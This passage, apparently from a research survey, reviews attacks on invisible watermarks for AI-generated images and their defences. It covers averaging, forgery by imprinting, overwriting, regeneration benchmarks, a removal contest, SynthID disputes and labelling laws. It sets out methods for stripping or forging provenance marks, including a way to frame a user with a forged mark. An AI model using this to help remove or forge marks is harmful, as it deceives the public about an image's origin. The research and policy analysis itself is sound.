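Some schemes add nearly the same pattern to every image. An attacker can extract this pattern by averaging many watermarked images and subtracting the average of many unmarked ones, which cancels out most of the content. Subtracting the pattern from a watermarked image removes the watermark, and adding it to an unmarked image forges one. The attacker doesn't need to know the scheme, and the unmarked images can be unrelated pictures from the internet.

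In *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*, Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024) tested averaging attacks on 12 schemes, using up to 5,000 images. Averaging lowered bit accuracy to 57% for DwtDctSvd and 56% for Gaussian Shading, a semantic scheme that hides a message in the starting noise, but removing the Gaussian Shading mark left visible flaws. Bit accuracy stayed above 95% for RivaGAN, SSL, HiDDeN and Stable Signature, which adapt their marks to the picture. The ranking is very different for regeneration attacks, which easily remove RivaGAN and SSL marks but are much less effective against Tree-Ring.

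Tree-Ring was vulnerable to averaging even though it marks the starting noise rather than the finished pixels. The average of its images shows ripples spreading from the corners, and the Fourier transform of those ripples has almost the same rings as the owner's secret pattern. Subtracting the ripples from marked images cut the true positive rate from 100% to 14% at a 1% false positive rate. When Yang and colleagues added the ripples to clean images, the detector accepted every forgery. With 500 or more images in the average, the forgeries' scores overlapped with those of genuine marked images, so no threshold could separate the two. Yang and colleagues question whether schemes like Tree-Ring are truly semantic, since part of the mark ends up as a fixed pattern in the pixels.

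Yang and colleagues recommend watermarks that depend on the content of each image. For schemes that can't be changed, they suggest giving each user several keys, so that the images an attacker collects contain a mix of patterns. Mixing three Tree-Ring keys raised the detector's AUROC after the attack from below 0.2 to above 0.7. They think this reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it.

### Forging a mark from a single image

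Forgery doesn't always require a collection of images. Saberi and colleagues had watermarking systems mark pictures of random noise, then blended those pictures into clean photographs. Enough of the mark survived for detectors to flag many of the photographs as watermarked. All the schemes they tested became less reliable, though RivaGAN held up best. The attacker only needs to be able to submit an image for marking or, with Tree-Ring, request a picture of noise.

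*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can forge a semantic watermark using a single marked image made by someone else. An unrelated public model, even one with a different architecture, can recover starting noise close enough to the original to carry the watermark. Keeping the generator secret was supposed to prevent anyone but its owner from recovering this noise.

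The attacker can then give the recovered noise to the public model with a new prompt, which yields an unrelated picture with the victim's mark. Alternatively, the attacker can start from an existing photograph and adjust its latent until the noise recovered from it resembles the victim's. Müller and colleagues used this second method, called imprinting, to put a mark on a photograph of the moon landing. They also adapted it to remove marks, by pushing a marked image's noise towards its opposite.

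The attacker in the experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table gives the share of imprinted images that the detector accepted, at a false positive rate of one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring.

| Generator that made the marked image | Gaussian Shading, 50 steps | Gaussian Shading, 150 steps | Tree-Ring, 50 steps | Tree-Ring, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
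| SDXL | 100% | 100% | 72% | 99% |
| PixArt-Σ | 91% | 96% | 55% | 84% |
| FLUX.1 | 66% | 95% | 12% | 23% |

Gaussian Shading can also identify the user who generated an image. In a pool of 100,000 users, the system attributed the forged image to the victim every time it detected the mark. An attacker could therefore frame a particular user with one picture that user had posted.

Imprinting visibly alters the photograph. PSNR was about 22 decibels after 50 steps and 20 after 150, a typical error of 8% to 10% of the brightness range. An attacker can preserve faces and text by pasting the original pixels back over them. Averaging 5,000 marked images worked far better than imprinting against Tree-Ring on FLUX.1, with 90% of its forgeries accepted, but it never forged a Gaussian Shading mark.

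Müller and colleagues found that changing the detection threshold did not stop the attacks. Later work made forgery cheaper. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) reproduces the new-prompt attack and reports that imprinting costs about 100 times as much per run. It also describes Plug-and-Plant, which transfers a mark without optimisation by regenerating the image with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. Its developers report that detectors accepted up to 100% of the forgeries.

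*Forging Tree-Ring* also describes a possible defence, in which a detector could look for a characteristic distortion in the forged noise before it checks the watermark. The distortion arises because the attacker's model differs from the owner's. The fingerprint database that Gowal and colleagues propose should also help, since a photograph with an imprinted mark would have no entry in it.

### Overwriting one watermark with another

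Embedding a watermark and removing one are similar tasks because both require a small change to an image that alters a detector's decision. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) tested whether an attacker could remove a watermark by adding another. They marked images from two collections with eight schemes, then applied each of six schemes on top.

Applying the same scheme a second time usually did the most damage to watermarks added to finished images. StegaStamp and two recent schemes, Pixel Seal and Video Seal, were almost never detected after the image was marked again with a different message. This reduced image quality less than half as much as the strongest regeneration attacks in *WAVES*. Tree-Ring and Stable Signature can't mark an existing image, but applying ZoDiac to images that carried their marks brought detection of both close to zero.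 ZoDiac and RoSteALS marks were the hardest to overwrite, and no single scheme reduced their true positive rates below 50%.

An attacker may not know which watermarking scheme a company used. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the scheme from the image alone with 88% to 95% accuracy. Choosing the overwriting scheme based on the classifier's prediction cut bit accuracy by 25% to 48%.

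Overwriting also leaves a new watermark that the attacker's detector can read, nearly always without error. The attacker can then claim to own the picture, and the original owner may have no readable mark to dispute the claim. Unlike the forgeries of Müller and colleagues, the new watermark carries the attacker's own message and doesn't make the image look like someone else's work. Overwriting a watermark with the same scheme requires that scheme's encoder, so the results for StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal don't directly apply to a company that keeps its encoder private.

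## Comparative benchmarks, watermarks in commercial use, and the law

Separate papers use different images, attack strengths and false positive rates, so their results are hard to compare. *WAVES* instead ran the same 26 attacks on Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and StegaStamp. It used three collections of 5,000 images with their prompts or captions: Stable Diffusion pictures, DALL-E 3 pictures and ordinary photographs.

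The team ran the attacks at several strengths and plotted the true positive rate (at a 0.1% false positive rate) against the damage to the image. The damage score combines eight quality measures, each scaled so that 10% of all attacked images fall below 0.1 and 90% fall below 0.9. The table gives averages over all strengths for some of the attacks.

| Attack | Image damage | Stable Signature detected | Tree-Ring detected | StegaStamp detected |
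|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diffusion regeneration | 0.32 | 0.1% | 61% | 94% |
| Four short regenerations in a row | 0.46 | 0% | 44% | 91% |
| Perturbing the latent, using the generator's own autoencoder | 0.24 | 99.8% | 45% | 100% |
| Surrogate trained on two users' marked images | 0.12 | 99.9% | 49% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 0.28 | 79% | 93% | 99.8% |
| Rotation by 9 to 45 degrees | 0.64 | 59% | 38% | 36% |
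| Blurring | 1.21 | 0% | 56% | 41% |

Stable Signature's mark comes from the retrained decoder that turns latents into images. Regeneration rebuilds the image with a different decoder, which was not trained to add the mark, so almost none of the mark survives.

Tree-Ring's detector must pass an image through the generator's autoencoder before it can estimate the starting noise. This estimate is inexact even for untouched images, and a faint change to the pixels can move the latent far enough to ruin it. The attack works best with the generator's own autoencoder. With a different one trained on the same images, average detection fell only to 89%. *WAVES* therefore advises companies not to build watermarked generators on public autoencoders.

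StegaStamp's designers trained it to survive being printed and photographed. Its decoder shares nothing with the image generator, so attacks on the generator's latents do not transfer to it. The tradeoff is a larger change to the pixels, which can leave visible flaws. Rotation and blurring still defeat it more than half the time, but they damage the picture far more than regeneration does.

Tracing an image to the user who generated it is harder than detecting the watermark. With a million possible users, regenerating the image once cut correct identification to 77% for StegaStamp and 26% for Tree-Ring.

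### Why earlier papers got different results

Zhao and colleagues found that Tree-Ring survived regeneration almost perfectly, but in *WAVES* its true positive rate was below 95% even at the weakest setting. Zhao's team tested one strength, 60 noising steps, at a 1% false positive rate, while *WAVES* used 40 to 200 steps at 0.1%. Attack strength can't fully explain the difference, because Tree-Ring did worse in *WAVES* even at 40 steps. The stricter threshold probably accounts for much of the rest, though the two teams also used different versions of Stable Diffusion for the attack.

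The disagreement over StegaStamp is about attacks that use surrogate classifiers. Saberi and colleagues needed pixel changes of 12 levels out of 255 to reduce its detector to chance, but *WAVES* tested changes only up to 8. The AUROC reported by Saberi and colleagues also reflects unmarked images, which they had altered to look marked, while *WAVES* counted only how many marked images the detector identified.

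The two teams also trained their surrogates differently. Saberi and colleagues used 15,000 images, half photographs and half marked copies, and found that adding noise to the training images helped the attack transfer to the real detector. The *WAVES* team used 3,000 generated images in its closest equivalent experiment, because larger sets seemed to cause overfitting. Its surrogate detected StegaStamp marks with nearly 100% accuracy, but attacks that fooled it had no effect on the real detector, presumably because the surrogate had learned to recognise some other feature of the marked images.

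Published results conflict on whether photographs can serve as the unmarked training images for an attack on Tree-Ring. Saberi and colleagues reported that their attack worked equally well with photographs and generated pictures. In *WAVES*, training on photographs failed completely, apparently because the classifier learned to tell photographs from generated images and ignored the mark. The difference matters for commercial generators that mark everything, since an attacker can't get unmarked output from them. *WAVES* also describes an attack that needs no unmarked images, in which a classifier is trained to distinguish two users' marked images. This attack removed Tree-Ring marks but was too imprecise to make one user's images pass as the other's.

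### A removal contest

In *WAVES*, StegaStamp did well against attackers who didn't know which scheme they faced. The NeurIPS 2024 contest "Erasing the Invisible" tested attackers with that knowledge in one track and without it in the other, using 300 marked images per track. The organisers scored detection at a 0.1% false positive rate and combined this score with a measure of image quality.

*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which removed 95.7% of the watermarks in the track where the watermarking method was secret. It removed 96.3% in the track where the method was known, with a modified StegaStamp watermark on half the images and a variant of Tree-Ring on the other half. Keeping the method secret therefore gave almost no protection, but the winners could submit images for scoring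 up to five times a day, and a real attacker might not have that feedback.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MARKNULL* that a newer attack, MarkNull, needs no such feedback and cut average bit accuracy across nine schemes to 53%, close to chance.

### Traces that removal leaves behind

Someone who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as an ordinary one. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, tested whether six removal methods achieve this. Two were Zhao and colleagues' regeneration attack and the random walk from *Watermarks in the Sand*. A third, UnMarker, alters the image directly without querying a detector. A fourth, CtrlRegen+, regenerates the image while trying to preserve its content and layout. The last two, the Next Frame Prediction Attack (NFPA) and Boundary Leakage, recover an image's starting noise and change it.

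For each method, Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a neural network to distinguish that method's output from ordinary images. At a target of 1% false positives, every network detected at least 99% of the processed images. A single network trained on all six methods detected 97.6%.

They then ran five of the methods on 150 images each, watermarked with a pseudorandom code of the kind Gunn and colleagues designed. An output counted as a success only if it lost its watermark, stayed close to the source image (an LPIPS of at most 0.35) and was not flagged by the forensic detector.

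| Method | Mark removed | Close to the source | Escaped the forensic detector | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Regeneration | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one output in 750 met all three conditions. In a separate count, regeneration removed the mark from 2 of 186 images and UnMarker removed it from all 186. Regeneration changed the images least, with a median LPIPS of 0.07 against 0.22 for UnMarker, so regeneration with heavier noise might have removed more marks. UnMarker's success contradicts Cao and colleagues, who describe it as ineffective against marks in the starting noise.

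The image experiments in *Watermarks in the Sand* covered only pixel-level watermarks, so the random walk's result here adds missing evidence on semantic ones. The attack removed a semantic watermark every time, but more than half of the images ended up too different from the source.

Each forensic detector was trained on the method it was meant to detect, an advantage that a platform may lack. Goonatilake and Ateniese did not show that the detectors would catch an unfamiliar method. Recompression also weakens the detectors. After JPEG compression at quality 75, an earlier version of the UnMarker detector caught about 75% of processed images at a 1% false positive rate and 28% at 0.1%.

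An attacker can adapt too, by adding small perturbations. These let 99.97% of CtrlRegen+ outputs evade a fixed detector, though a newly trained detector then separated them perfectly from ordinary images. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove, for an idealised model of images, that a remover could leave no trace, but they don't know how to build such a remover for Stable Diffusion.

The detectors can also lead to false accusations. They flagged between 0.4% and 4% of images that had been lightly regenerated or retouched but had never been through a full removal attack. Cropping and resizing can erase a pseudorandom-code mark, and people do both for innocent reasons. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore recommend using the scores to screen images, not to prove that someone removed a watermark.

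### SynthID's record

SynthID has become the most valuable target for these attacks. Google had marked more than 20 billion items with SynthID when it announced SynthID checks in its Gemini app, according to its *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026) reported that the total had passed 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. OpenAI and NVIDIA have also adopted SynthID, so a weakness in its design could affect far more than Google's own images.

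Researchers and hobbyists say they have found weaknesses in SynthID, Google's watermark. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their tool, UnMarker, removed most of the SynthID marks they tested, but Google disputed their success rate. In April 2026 a developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID without inside access. The edited images fooled detectors and differed only slightly from the originals, according to techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*. Google rejected Aloshdenny's claim too. Cao and colleagues later reported that MarkNull evaded SynthID on every image they tried.

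Journalists have judged the watermark itself more favorably. The headline of Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) also states that SynthID doesn't solve AI misinformation. Both sides could be right, since a watermark may resist every attack a journalist would think to try and still fail against a specialist's. To settle the dispute, Google and the attackers would have to agree on a set of images, a limit on visible damage and a false positive rate.

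SynthID checks can also give users unreliable answers when nobody has attacked the watermark. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about a doctored photograph, posted by the White House, that showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying. Gemini first said it had found signs that the picture was altered with Google's AI, then called the picture authentic, and finally said that Google's AI had not made it. Google says that Gemini checks for the watermark and also applies "its own reasoning", so the chatbot may have misreported a correct watermark reading, but a user who sees only its answer can't tell whether it did.

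### Defences for a whole system

Restricting access to a watermark detector deprives attackers of feedback. Google first tested its SynthID Detector with journalists and media professionals but has since opened it to everyone. The public needs that access to check pictures, but it also makes query-based attacks such as WEvade possible.

Training against attacks works best for damage that the designers expect. *WAVES* found that training Stable Signature's extractor on blurred and rotated images made it more robust to both but slightly reduced image quality. The paper suggests adding regeneration and adversarial perturbations to the training. The contest gives reason for caution, since entrants who knew the method defeated a modified version of StegaStamp, the most heavily trained of the three schemes.

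Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a certain size can corrupt the mark. The limits proven so far are too low to protect against the transfer attack of Hu and colleagues.

**Combining several signals** can cover the weaknesses of each. *WAVES* suggests using two watermarks with different weak points. For instance, Stable Signature withstands the latent perturbations that defeat Tree-Ring. But regeneration weakens both, and a system that flags an image when either detector responds will also have the false positives of both.

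Google pairs SynthID with C2PA metadata. The metadata is cryptographically signed, so it is much harder to forge than a watermark, while the watermark can survive a screenshot that discards the metadata. The combination protects well against accidental loss and makes forgery harder, but it adds little against deliberate removal, because an attacker who removes the watermark can discard the metadata just as easily.

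### What the pledges and laws demand

In July 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House they would develop robust ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, through watermarking, provenance records or both. The voluntary pledge set no test of robustness, and a company could meet it with metadata alone.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed that summer, gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026.

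A voluntary code of practice is meant to show providers how to comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, was based on the view that no single technique is enough. It called for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, marks that survive common edits and deliberate attacks, and a free way for the public to check content.

California's AI Transparency Act sets the most demanding standard. It covers generators with more than a million monthly users and requires a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Providers must also offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to August 2, 2026.

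Companies can meet a standard that covers only everyday handling. In *WAVES*, StegaStamp kept 99.8% detection under JPEG compression at a strict false positive rate, although a moderate rotation would make it fail. No image watermark that outsiders have tested thoroughly is extraordinarily difficult for a specialist to remove, and the claims about SynthID remain in dispute. Much therefore depends on how regulators read "technically feasible". If it means the best available method, a company could comply with a watermark that experts can remove. Neither law specifies an attack, a limit on image damage or a false positive rate, and without those a regulator can't determine whether a watermark passes.

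The requirement for public checking conflicts with the requirement for robustness, because attackers can also query a free detector. Robustness is even harder to achieve for open generators. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, so a developer who publishes a generator's weights must still mark its output robustly. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the generator to stop adding the watermark, as Hu and colleagues did with Stable Signature.
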